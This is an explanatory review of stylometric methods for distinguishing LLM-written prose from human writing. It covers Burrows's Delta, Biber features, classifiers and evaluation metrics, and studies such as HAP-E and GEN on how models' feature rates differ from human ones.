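# Telling LLM prose from human writing by stylometric features, and how well such detectors transfer between corpora

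## What is a stylometric feature vector, and how does a classifier use one?

Stylometry measures writing style by counting features such as how often a text uses "the", how long its sentences are, and how soon its vocabulary starts to repeat. A stylometric detector uses these counts to decide whether a person or a large language model (LLM) wrote a text. A false alarm can put a student who wrote their own essay before a disciplinary board, and a miss lets undisclosed machine text circulate as reporting or testimony. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* that these stakes call for explanations a non-expert can follow, and a count is easier to explain than the output of a neural network.

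### From disputed authors to Burrows's Delta

The methods come from authorship attribution, which tries to determine which of several known writers produced an unsigned text. Scholars long worked from checklists of striking habits, such as an author's favorite nouns. Kestemont (2014), in *Function Words in Authorship Attribution*, explains that such lists are weak because rare words vary with the topic and are the first thing a forger copies. In the 1960s, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace turned to common words instead. Argamon and Levitan, in *Measuring the Usefulness of Function Words for Authorship Attribution*, credit their work on the Federalist Papers, a set of eighteenth-century political essays, with the proposal that a small number of very common words can indicate a writer's style.

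Function words are the closed class of small grammatical words like "the", "of" and "but". Everyone who writes in a language has to use them, and Kestemont cites an estimate that they make up less than 0.04% of our vocabulary but over half of the words we speak. Their frequency also depends less on topic than that of nouns. There is weaker evidence for another claim stylometrists often make, that writers do not consciously control them. The experiments Kestemont found tested readers, who for instance overlook the letter f in "of", and writers may well pay more attention. Function words also vary with genre. Personal pronouns depend so strongly on narrative perspective that many researchers delete them before the analysis.

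The frequency of a single word is not enough to identify an author. In *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts*, Savoy (2026) counts "the" in two novels by Dickens and finds 9,419 among the 150,603 words of *Oliver Twist* (about 63 per 1,000) but 4,247 among the 91,027 of *The Mystery of Edwin Drood* (about 47 per 1,000). The difference is large enough that a significance test would lead us to attribute the novels to two different people.

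Burrows (2002), in *'Delta'*, pooled many common words into a single distance. Take the *m* most frequent words of a collection. For each word *i*, find its relative frequency *f* in a text *T*, subtract the word's mean over the collection and divide by its standard deviation:

$$z_i(T) = \frac{f_i(T) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

A z-score of 1.5 means that the text uses the word one and a half standard deviations more often than the average text does. Delta is the mean absolute difference between the z-scores of two texts:

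$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left| z_i(A) - z_i(B) \right|$$

Burrows divided by the standard deviation in order to "treat all of these words as markers of potentially equal power". Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution*, checked what happens without that step: words ranked below about 100 then contribute next to nothing, and the few that remain do not sort novels by author at all well. (They write Delta as a sum and leave out the division by *m*, which changes no ranking as long as *m* stays fixed.)

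To attribute a text, a researcher computes its Delta to every candidate and picks the candidate with the smallest value. Some candidate is always nearest, so the result depends on which candidates are included. When Savoy ran Delta on Luke's Gospel, the nearest book was always Matthew, which shares many passages with it almost word for word. The Acts of the Apostles was nearest only after Savoy removed Matthew and Mark.

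In *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* (2006), Stein and Argamon identified the formula's assumptions. The mean cancels in the subtraction, so the collection affects Delta only through the standard deviations. Delta also treats each word as independent of the others. They concluded that Delta suits only documents of one well-defined text type. Training a detector of LLM text on news and applying it to fiction violates that condition.

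### What goes into the vector

A stylometric feature vector is a list of numbers that each measure one countable property of a text's style. It leaves out the argument, the facts and the order of the paragraphs. Detecting LLM prose differs from attributing a text to an author because neither class is a single writer. "Human" covers thousands of people, and "LLM" may cover dozens of models. Savoy also calls reliable attribution rather difficult when texts are clearly shorter than 5,000 words, and detection corpora often hold passages of a few hundred. Researchers therefore use features well beyond common words. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) use 14 numbers per text in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, while El Attar and colleagues use 284.

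Many studies start from the Biber features, 66 or 67 lexical and grammatical categories that the linguist Douglas Biber used to distinguish registers, which are varieties of language used in particular situations, such as news, fiction or conversation. *Human-AI Parallel Corpus* (Reinhart, 2025) lists 66 of them with examples. They include nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "adjustment"), contractions, hedges such as "almost", and present participial clauses, as in "Smiling at the guard, she walked in".

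N-grams are runs of *n* consecutive items. With an underscore for the space, the character 3-grams of "the cat" are "the", "he_", "e_c", "_ca" and "cat". N-grams can also be made from parts of speech, so "the old house" yields the pairs determiner–adjective and adjective–noun. According to Kestemont, character n-grams have done best in authorship attribution, possibly because a text contains more of them than words. They also vary with subject matter, and they are hard to interpret, as Savoy points out by asking what a frequent "ui" could mean stylistically.

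Lexical diversity is usually the type-token ratio, distinct words divided by all words, which falls as a text gets longer. Entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its use over its vocabulary:

$$H = -\sum_{w} p(w)\log_2 p(w)$$

where *p(w)* is the share of the text that word *w* takes up. "The dog saw the cat" has four distinct words among five, a ratio of 0.8, and an entropy of about 1.92 bits; five different words would give 2.32.

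Readability formulas combine sentence length with word length. The Gunning Fog index is 0.4 times the sum of the average sentence length and the percentage of words with three or more syllables. A text with 20-word sentences and 15% long words therefore scores 14, which is meant to be the years of schooling a reader needs. Punctuation features can be as simple as the share of characters that are punctuation marks. *SV-Detect* (2026) includes a more detailed set, with rates per 1,000 characters for dashes, curly quotation marks and two ways of typing an ellipsis.

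### From text to numbers

A program can count "the" by matching words, but it needs grammatical analysis to count participial clauses. In the usual pipeline, described in *Neurobiber* (Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a parser labels every word with its part of speech and grammatical role, and hand-written rules then identify each construction. "It doesn't seem likely" adds one to each of the counts for the pronoun "it", negation, contractions and the verb "seem". The program divides the counts by the length of the text, commonly giving a rate per 1,000 words. In a 500-word passage, one extra clause raises the rate by 2, so the rates of rare features are unstable. For short texts, Alkiek and colleagues offer a cruder alternative that records only whether a feature occurs in each stretch of, say, 100 words.

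Parser errors carry over into the feature counts. Reinhart used an R package named pseudobibeR, and its description on CRAN, the public archive of R software, says that irregular spelling and odd punctuation will probably make its output unreliable. CRAN's *Package {pseudobibeR}* adds that some of the rules rely on local cues and are approximations. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* addresses this by using only English news, where parsers perform very well. Parser errors can introduce bias as well as noise. If the human half of a corpus has more typing errors than the machine half, the parser will make more mistakes on the human half, and a classifier can use those mistakes to separate the two even when they reflect no difference in grammar.

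The last step before classification is to standardise each feature with the z-score formula above. Shan and colleagues compute the mean and standard deviation from the training texts alone, and El Attar and colleagues also fit all their preprocessing on training data. This prevents information about the test texts from leaking into the training.

### A worked example

The figures are invented. Suppose the training texts have the means and standard deviations in the table, measured in occurrences per 1,000 words, and a classifier is given two new texts.

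| Feature | Training mean | Standard deviation | Human text | LLM text | z, human | z, LLM | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominalizations | 20 | 8 | 16 | 32 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Present participial clauses | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Contractions | 12 | 10 | 17 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 |

Delta between the two texts is (2.0 + 2.0 + 1.5) / 3, or about 1.83. Participial clauses and nominalizations contribute equally to this score because their rates are standardised. With raw rates, the difference of 16 in nominalizations would have counted four times as much as the difference of 4 in participial clauses.

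Delta says how far apart the texts are but not which one is the machine's. For that a classifier needs labelled examples. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted z-scores with a constant, and squeezes the total *s* into a probability:

$$P(\text{LLM}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \beta_3 z_3$$

If training produces a constant of −0.2 and weights of 0.8 for nominalizations, 1.2 for participial clauses and −0.6 for contractions, the human text scores −0.2 − 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −1.5, which gives a probability of 0.18 that an LLM wrote it. The LLM text scores −0.2 + 1.2 + 1.8 + 0.6 = 3.4, a probability of 0.97. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels both texts correctly.

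### Classifiers, and what a weighted sum cannot do

Training a logistic regression means finding the weights that make the known labels most probable. With dozens of overlapping features, the weights can grow large to fit chance patterns in the training set, so most researchers add a penalty on their size. The lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, which removes those features from the model. Shan and colleagues instead penalize the squared weights, which shrinks them all but generally removes none.

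A linear support vector machine (SVM) also computes a weighted sum, but training sets the weights so that the boundary between the two classes has the widest possible margin. The boundary's position therefore depends on the texts closest to it. El Attar and colleagues use a linear SVM that penalizes errors on the rarer class more heavily.

A random forest instead combines many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the training texts. Each fork in a tree compares one feature with a cut-off, such as 25 nominalizations per 1,000 words, and the result determines which branch the text follows. Each path ends in a label, and the forest assigns the text the most common label among its trees.

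The forks let a forest use interactions, where the meaning of one feature depends on another. Suppose human academics write many nominalizations and few contractions, human bloggers do the reverse, and a model produces texts with many of both or few of both. Neither feature separates the classes alone. No weighted sum of the two can either, because the scores of the two machine profiles add up to the same total as those of the two human profiles, so the machine scores can't both be higher than both human scores. A tree can separate the classes with only two levels of forks. Logistic regression and the linear SVM can do so only if someone adds the combination as a separate feature or, for the SVM, uses a non-linear version.

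How much this matters depends on the model that wrote the text. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) trained random forests and lasso regressions on Biber features to tell human writing from one LLM at a time. The two methods performed about equally on instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions. On base models, which are trained only to continue text, the lasso's accuracy dropped to around 75%, well below the forests'. The researchers infer that the forests did better by using interactions between features. That is likely, but a forest can also pick up a single feature that is unusual at both extremes, which a weighted sum misses, so the gap alone does not show that interactions are the cause.

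### Parallel corpora and two kinds of test

If the human texts in a training set are about chemistry and the machine texts are about holidays, a classifier can do well by detecting topic instead of style. Researchers can guard against this with a parallel corpus, which in this literature means human texts paired with LLM texts generated from the same prompt or opening, not texts paired with translations. Reinhart and colleagues gave each model about 500 words of a human text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with the next 500 words of the human text. One of their two collections is the Human-AI Parallel English corpus.

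Other pairs of human and LLM texts are matched less closely. El Attar and colleagues use continuations of a 30-word opening, and many of the prompts in Shan and colleagues' corpus contain little more than a title or a question. The less text a pair shares, the more its two texts can differ for reasons other than who wrote them. One of the Reddit prompts asks for an answer in a ten-year-old's voice, so any resulting change in vocabulary is due to the prompt as much as to the model.

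A within-corpus test trains the classifier on part of a corpus and scores it on the rest. A cross-corpus test scores it on a corpus that supplied no training texts. The two corpora may differ in genre, prompt, generator (the LLM that wrote the machine texts) or human population, and researchers call any such difference distribution shift. Published results come more often from within-corpus tests, which are easier. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), on detection in Russian, cites studies that selected features within one type of text, reported high scores on that type and never tested transfer.

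### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of texts a classifier labels correctly. It makes a classifier look better than it is when most of the texts belong to one class. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) reports 99.46% accuracy for a linear classifier on Biber features that sorted texts into student reports from before LLMs, expert writing and LLM output. The paper's error percentages imply a test set of roughly 1,500 texts, about 84% of them from LLMs, so labeling every text "LLM" would score about 84%.

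The false-positive rate, the share of human texts wrongly labelled as machine-generated, matters most to an accused writer. The classifier labelled none of the students' reports in the test set as LLM text, and only one expert document. But the test set had only about 170 student reports, and zero errors in 170 is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%.

Both measures depend on the threshold, unlike AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports AUROC above 0.9 in every register for plain logistic regression on Biber features, which suggests that a weighted sum is often sufficient within a corpus.

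Macro F1, unlike AUROC, is computed from the assigned labels. For each class, precision is the share of texts given that label that belong to the class, and recall is the share of texts in the class that the classifier labels correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two classes' F1 scores. Suppose two human texts score 0.6 and 0.7, two machine texts score 0.8 and 0.9, and the classifier labels any text scoring above 0.5 as machine-written. Both machine texts score higher than both human texts, so AUROC is 1. But all four texts get the machine label, so the false-positive rate is 100%, accuracy is 50% and macro F1 is 0.33.

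Real detectors come close to this. El Attar and colleagues' SVM kept an AUROC of 0.951 on texts whose genre and model family were both absent from training, but its macro F1 fell to 0.602. They explain that distribution shift moves the scores while the decision boundary stays fixed. Shift cannot be the whole cause, because macro F1 was only 0.787 even when the training and test texts had the same genre and model. In that setting, AUROC was 0.989 and the average recall of the two classes was 0.954. High recall with a low F1 points to poor precision in the smaller class, which results from imbalanced test sets.

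### Neural detectors

Neural detectors process the raw text instead of counting properties from a hand-written list. Some are language models that researchers have trained further on labelled human and machine examples, from which the models learn their own internal features. Others need no such training and measure how predictable each word is to a language model, given the words before it.

Within one corpus, the advantage of a neural detector over stylometric counts depends heavily on which counts are used. El Attar and colleagues trained Longformer, a neural network for long texts, on the same mixed collection as their SVM. It reached an AUROC of 0.985, compared with 0.969 for the SVM's 284 features. *SV-Detect* compares a much more limited set of punctuation and stock-phrase counts with a detector built on steering vectors, which are directions in a language model's internal activations.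 The counts alone scored 0.76 to 0.82 on one benchmark and 0.88 to 0.91 on another, and the neural detector scored between 0.09 and 0.24 higher. But translating the detector's directions back into vocabulary produced words that overlapped substantially with the highest-weighted counts, so part of what it had learned was probably the same surface patterns.

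## How closely do LLMs match human feature frequencies?

LLMs use some constructions several times as often as people do and others half as often. Reinhart and colleagues measured these differences on their Human-AI Parallel English corpus (HAP-E).

### Building HAP-E

The researchers started with 12,000 human texts in six genres: academic writing, news, fiction, spoken word (such as podcast transcripts), blogs, and television and film scripts. Six models each continued the first 500-word chunk of every text, and the researchers compared these continuations with the second chunk of the human text.

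Two of the models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o Mini. The other four were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3 at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Models sometimes refused or returned something too short to use. If any of the six failed on a text, the researchers dropped that text for all of them. This left 8,290 texts, each with two human chunks and six model outputs, for a total of 66,320 chunks. The loss was most visible in the academic part, which shrank from 2,000 open-access articles to 1,227, according to *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models*. If the failures cluster in particular kinds of text, the rates below describe only the kinds that all six models would continue. To check other material, Reinhart and colleagues built a second corpus the same way from the Corpus of Contemporary American English,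 with 9,615 texts in eight registers.

### Rates and overused words

The table gives GPT-4o's rates for four features as multiples of the human rate.

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o rate ÷ human rate | Paired Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | "Smiling, she left" | 5.3 | 1.38 |
| "That" clauses as subject | "the graphs that appear above" | 2.6 | 0.77 |
| Nominalizations | "development" | 2.1 | 1.23 |
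| Phrasal coordination | "habitats and forests" | 1.9 | 0.81 |

Paired Cohen's *d* is usually the average difference within a pair of texts divided by the standard deviation of those differences, so it increases with both the size and the consistency of the differences. That is why nominalizations have a larger *d* than "that" clauses despite the smaller ratio. If the differences followed a bell curve, a *d* of 1.38 would mean that GPT-4o's text had the higher rate in about 92% of pairs, and a *d* of 0.77 would mean about 78%.

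GPT-4o overuses participial clauses, such as the two in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The other instruction-tuned models also overuse them, at two to five times the human rate, and use nominalizations at one and a half to two times the human rate. Reinhart and colleagues describe this style as dense and noun-heavy. GPT-4o also uses the agentless passive ("the law was changed") about half as often as people do.

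The models do not all deviate in the same direction, though. Both GPT-4o models use more downtoners, such as "barely" and "nearly", than people do, while all the Llama models use fewer. GPT-4o joins clauses with coordinating conjunctions less often than people do, and Llama does so more often. A detector that learns one model's rates may therefore treat some features as evidence of LLM writing when, for another model, they are evidence of human writing.

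The differences in vocabulary are larger still. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate, "tapestry" at 155 times and "intricate" at 119 times. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs and "amidst" in 27%. The instruction-tuned Llama models also overused "camaraderie" and "palpable", but less. These words would be normal in a novel, but they stand out because the models also use them in news and academic prose.

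Such ratios need checking by hand, because a few documents can produce them. Llama 3 8B used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one output repeated the name 308 times. The smaller instruction-tuned Llama overused "continuation" by the same factor, partly because some of its outputs began with a line introducing the continuation of the text.

### Base models, larger models and instruction tuning

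In HAP-E, neither instruction tuning nor a larger size made models write more like people. The Llama 3 base models used most features at rates close to the human ones, and their instruction-tuned versions were much further away. The 70-billion-parameter models differed from human writing in broadly the same ways as the 8-billion-parameter ones, and GPT-4o differed in the same ways as GPT-4o Mini. When Reinhart and colleagues used a classifier to identify the source of each text, it mostly erred by confusing two sizes of the same model.

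This is good evidence that something in instruction tuning changes style. A tuned Llama starts from the base model, so the choice of pretraining texts cannot by itself explain why the two write differently. But we can make this comparison for only one model family in the corpus, since OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-4o. Instruction tuning also combines several steps, including training on example answers and on human ratings, and we cannot tell from HAP-E which step is responsible. The companies do not fully document these steps.

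One later study disputes that tuning plays a role. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) compared four base models with their tuned versions on 24 surface markers, such as headers, bullet points and "delve into", and found no significant difference in any pair (the lowest p-value was 0.26).

The averages rose in three of the four pairs, and for the small model OLMo 1B they rose from 8 times the human baseline to 105 times. If the average covers all 24 markers, headers alone, at about 2,100 times the baseline, contribute about 87 of that 105. When markers vary this much, even a large real difference can fail to reach significance. Mahapatra also used a general collection of web and book text as the human baseline rather than matched continuations, which makes the effects of genre and tuning harder to separate.

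Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) provide evidence on the other side in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, which studies constructions that slow readers down, such as long stacks of nouns and rare word pairs. They translated each sentence of a model's output into Japanese and back, then counted the constructions that disappeared. The model had used these constructions although another wording was available. Translation software tends to replace unusual wording whoever wrote it, but comparisons between models still hold because the same software processed every model's output. For Olmo 3, an open model with three published versions, the effects were larger in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model, and larger still in the reasoning model.

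Clark and colleagues suspect that training for mathematics and code pushes models towards brevity. When they fine-tuned a model with a penalty on length, it moved towards compressed, less human-like constructions, including some that the fine-tuning had not covered. This shows that pressure towards brevity can change style, but it is still unknown whether it did so in commercial models.

### How much do human texts vary?

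In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave 16 models the first 500 words of texts from a corpus of contemporary British English and compared the outputs with the rest of each text. A difference between the two is hard to interpret without knowing how much a human text changes from one half to the next, so their score accounts for that change.

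Their measurements are six dimensions that Biber derived from features that tend to occur together. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for example, both raise a text's score for narrative. For each dimension *d*, the benchmark takes the average difference between the human continuation and the model's, and divides it by the standard error of the differences between the two human parts:

$$b_d = \frac{\overline{v_{\text{human},d} - v_{\text{model},d}}}{SE_d}, \qquad B = \sqrt{\sum_d b_d^2}$$

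*B* combines the dimensions into a single number, and a lower value is better. On the dimension running from involved, conversational prose to informational prose, the second parts of the human texts scored 1.5 points lower on average than the first parts, so even a perfect copy of the opening's style would not have matched the human continuation.

Most models shifted texts towards informational prose and towards explicit reference, away from words such as "here" and "yesterday" whose meaning depends on the situation. They reproduced the narrative dimension fairly well. The 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 came closest overall, with an average shift comparable to the one between the two human parts. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did well. Milička and colleagues found that newer or larger models did not necessarily score better. The newest models in the benchmark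 included GPT-4.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet.

The Czech analysis used eight dimensions, and no model came near the human baseline. The best, Claude 3 Opus, scored close to 40, and the worst models in English scored only slightly higher than that. The size of the gap between the languages is uncertain, because a standard error shrinks as a corpus grows and *B* tends to rise with the number of dimensions. But some models missed the human style on all eight dimensions in Czech, while none missed it on all six in English.

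Part of the benchmark's gap between base and instruction-tuned models may come from how researchers prompt them, rather than from the tuning itself. Base models received only the text to continue, while tuned models also received an instruction. Instructions alone can change style a good deal. With ChatGPT's long system prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote more like GPT-4 and GPT-4o than like itself with a short prompt.

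### Function words and vocabulary

The noun-heavy style leaves less room for function words. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, compared 50 student essays and 50 Wikipedia entries with 200 texts that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote on the same topics in November 2023. They counted the 27 most frequent function words and used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of words that account for most of the variation between texts. ChatGPT used fewer function words overall, except for "and", which it often used to join nouns and adjectives. The 50 most frequent words in its texts included 18 content words, such as "ethical" and "education", compared with two in the human texts, "people" and "other".

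ChatGPT also adapted less than people did to the type of text. Human essays and encyclopedia entries differed clearly on the main component, but ChatGPT's did not (p = 0.697) when the prompts asked for 1,000 words. With differently worded prompts, ChatGPT's essays and entries did differ, but by less than the human ones. Within each type, Dentella and colleagues found that ChatGPT's texts varied about as much as the human texts, even though many people had written the human texts. These results cover one old model, which was given no sample of human writing to follow.

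*Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) compares the vocabulary of essays by 240 people and four ChatGPT models, all answering the same question. Each model answered it 30 times. The people were in eight groups of 30, divided by education and by whether English was their first language. One of the six measures is the average number of distinct words in every stretch of 50 words, with inflected forms of a word counted as the same word. Unlike the plain type-token ratio, this measure does not fall as a text gets longer.

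| Writer | Distinct words per 50, mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Eight human groups | 38.3 to 38.7 | 1.6 to 2.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 41.3 | 0.6 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 41.5 | 0.6 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 44.2 | 0.8 |
| ChatGPT-o4 mini | 45.0 | 0.6 |

The two newer models are further from the human writers than the two older ones, and o4 mini's average lies more than three human standard deviations above the human mean. The human groups, from high-school graduates to people with doctorates, did not differ significantly from one another. The models came close to people only in how often they used words with overlapping meanings. Kendro and colleagues paid their participants a flat fee, so some may have hurried and varied their words less than they could have. The models' standard deviations are also small partly because the study compares 30 answers from one model with answers from 30 people.

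Shan and colleagues likewise found that lexical diversity in LLM documents was about two standard deviations above the human average. Yet *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that humans use a larger vocabulary and more varied phrases. The results are compatible because the second study counts across a whole corpus. For example, if ten essays each use nearly the same 200 distinct words, every essay looks varied even though the collection has a small vocabulary.

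### Newer models

*Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* compares student reports and statisticians' articles with continuations of HAP-E's academic openings by GPT-4o and three models from 2025 (GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). Taken together, the four models' texts had longer words and more participles, nominalizations and adjectives before nouns than either group of human texts. The human texts were not continuations of the same openings, so differences in subject and genre probably account for some of this.

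Clark and colleagues tested nine newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. All nine used more rare word sequences than the human baselines, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that usually take living ones, as in a conversation "eating its own tail". The baselines for chat and coding were rough; film subtitles, for example, stood in for human chat. The essay baseline was a better match because students had answered the same assignments. Models can still improve. Opus 5.5 had lower values than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, eight of them with non-overlapping confidence intervals.

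Two other comparisons show some models closer to people than others. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), linguistic features separated GPT-5's responses from human ones with 0.925 accuracy, down from 0.983 for GPT-4. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), models were asked to imitate individual reviewers. Gemini 3 Pro came closest to the human reviews, while GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were less similar to them.

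### Why matching every average is not enough

Even if a future model matched the human average on every feature, a classifier could still separate its texts from human ones if the model's texts varied less from one to the next. For example, suppose humans and the model both average 3 participial clauses per 1,000 words, with a standard deviation of 2 for humans and 0.5 for the model. A 1,000-word text with 7 such clauses is then almost certainly human, and one with exactly 3 is more likely to be the model's.

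Even if a model's texts match the average and spread of each feature in human texts, they could still combine the features differently. For example, nominalizations and participial clauses might rise and fall together in human texts, with a correlation of 0.8, but be unrelated in the model's. The difference between a text's two z-scores would then have a standard deviation of about 0.63 in human texts and 1.41 in the model's. A text 1.5 standard deviations above average on one feature and 1.5 below on the other would not look unusual on either alone, but its difference of 3 would be nearly five standard deviations from the mean for human texts and only about two for the model's.

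Averages over several genres can hide a mismatch too. If people use 2 participial clauses per 1,000 words in one genre and 8 in another, a model that uses 5 in both matches the human average but is off by 3 in each genre.

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* therefore compares whole distributions, one register at a time. It represents each text by 67 standardised Biber features and computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between human texts *x* and machine texts *y*:

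$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

The function *k* is near 1 for two texts with similar features and near 0 for two that are far apart. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. For the *k* used here, the underlying distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical, including their spreads and correlations. To allow for chance, the researchers repeatedly drew two separate sets of human texts and measured the distance between them. With 600 texts in each set, the upper limit for these distances was about 0.0025 in every register.

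They tested seven instruction-tuned open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Apertus families on conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, short stories and news. The task was harder than in HAP-E because the prompt described the text, for instance by its title and abstract, instead of including its opening. All seven models fell outside the human range in all five registers. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt sometimes helped, but never brought a model into the human range. The ranking depended on the register and did not follow model size. The Qwen models were closest for conversation, stories and news, and Apertus 70B was closest for academic and how-to writing.

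The models' texts also tended to have a smaller total variance across the 67 features than human texts in every register except conversation, where they varied more. In academic writing, Apertus 70B and Llama 3.1 8B matched the human total, but their MMD was still outside the human range. Their texts must therefore differ from human ones in the averages, the correlations or how the variance is distributed among the features.

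## How well do the features separate human and LLM text within one corpus?

A classifier that uses only simple counts can correctly label more than 90% of test texts when it is trained and tested on texts from the same corpus. The exact figure depends largely on which model wrote the machine half. In the widest recent test, Shan and colleagues built a corpus called GEN and applied logistic regression to 14 features.

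### The GEN corpus

GEN contains 4,998 human texts in five genres: Wikipedia articles, WikiHow guides, abstracts of research papers, answers on Reddit, and short stories posted on Reddit. Eight models wrote about 1,000 texts each in every genre, 39,916 in all. They are a smaller and a larger version from each of four open-weight families, which anyone can download: Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. (GEN also includes human texts that LLMs edited, which the features separate from human writing much less well.)

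Shan and colleagues started with 26 candidate features and kept 14, dropping those that overlapped heavily or added nothing. Five of the 14 describe vocabulary: lexical diversity, entropy, the share of long words, lexical density (the share of words that carry content) and burstiness. Burstiness is the standard deviation of how often each word appears in a text, divided by the mean, so it is high when a few words make up much of the text. The other nine features cover text length, sentence length, depth of grammatical nesting, readability, and the shares of vowels, consonants and punctuation marks.

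For each test, the researchers drew equal numbers of human and machine texts, trained on 80% of them and tested on the rest. They did this ten times and averaged the results. With all genres and models mixed, accuracy was 91.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows the results when the machine texts came from a single model.

| Model | Accuracy, all genres mixed | Hardest single genre | Easiest single genre |
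|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 99.1% | 98.8% (abstracts) | 99.9% (Reddit answers) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 98.8% | 98.2% (abstracts) | 99.7% (Reddit answers) |
| Gemma 12B | 98.2% | 98.4% (WikiHow) | 99.6% (stories) |
| Gemma 27B | 98.1% | 98.5% (WikiHow) | 99.7% (stories) |
| Llama 8B | 97.8% | 96.5% (Wikipedia) | 99.3% (Reddit answers) |
| Llama 70B | 95.4% | 95.3% (Wikipedia) | 98.2% (Reddit answers) |
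| Qwen 72B | 92.5% | 90.4% (abstracts) | 99.0% (stories) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.5% | 84.2% (abstracts) | 95.7% (stories) |

The larger model in each family was harder to detect, although the difference was negligible for Gemma. In HAP-E, larger models were not harder to detect. The Qwen results need some caution because Shan and colleagues describe all eight models as instruction-tuned, but the download names they list for the two Qwen models are those of the base versions. A base model may respond to an instruction by rambling or repeating it, which would make its texts easy to detect for reasons that have little to do with style.

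GPT-OSS 120B is the clear exception, almost 20 points below the smaller GPT-OSS model. Shan and colleagues conclude that its texts are exceptionally human-like in stylometric terms. Their evidence supports this only for the 14 features they used, few of which measure grammar. None counts, for example, the participial clauses or nominalizations that GPT-4o consistently overused in HAP-E.

### Why lexical diversity and entropy rank highest

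To find out which features matter, Shan and colleagues computed permutation importance. They describe it as the accuracy a classifier loses when they shuffle one feature's values among the training texts and train again. They did this in 14 conditions: one with everything mixed, one for each genre and one for each model. A feature's stability score is its mean importance over the 14 conditions divided by the standard deviation:

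$$s_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

A feature that is worth 10 points of accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of 5, scores 2. With a standard deviation of 20, it would score 0.5. A feature worth only 0.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.1 would also score 2, so the score means little without the mean importance.

Lexical diversity and entropy were the two most important features when everything was mixed. They were also most often among the top five, lexical diversity in 13 of the 14 conditions and entropy in 12. Burstiness ranked third in the mixed case, but its importance varied more from one condition to another.

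The two most stable features, lexical diversity and entropy, still varied widely in importance. Lexical diversity contributed 41 points for GPT-OSS 20B, 5 for Gemma 27B and none for GPT-OSS 120B. Entropy contributed 29 points for Gemma 27B and none for research abstracts. It is also not quite clear what these numbers measure. Among the shortest quarter of the texts, shuffling lexical diversity lowered accuracy by 45 points, from 93% to about chance. That is surprising if the classifier really could retrain on the 13 other features. The scores may show how heavily a trained classifier relies on a feature rather than how much information that feature alone contains.

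Both features rank high because the models in GEN repeat themselves less than people do and spread their words more evenly. On average, the machine texts scored one standard deviation higher than the human ones on entropy and about two higher on lexical diversity. A difference in length alone should not produce both gaps, because the type-token ratio falls as a text grows, while entropy tends to rise. When Shan and colleagues removed the two features that count words and sentences, accuracy was still 91.0%. When they sorted the texts into four groups by length and trained a classifier on each, lexical diversity ranked first in all four.

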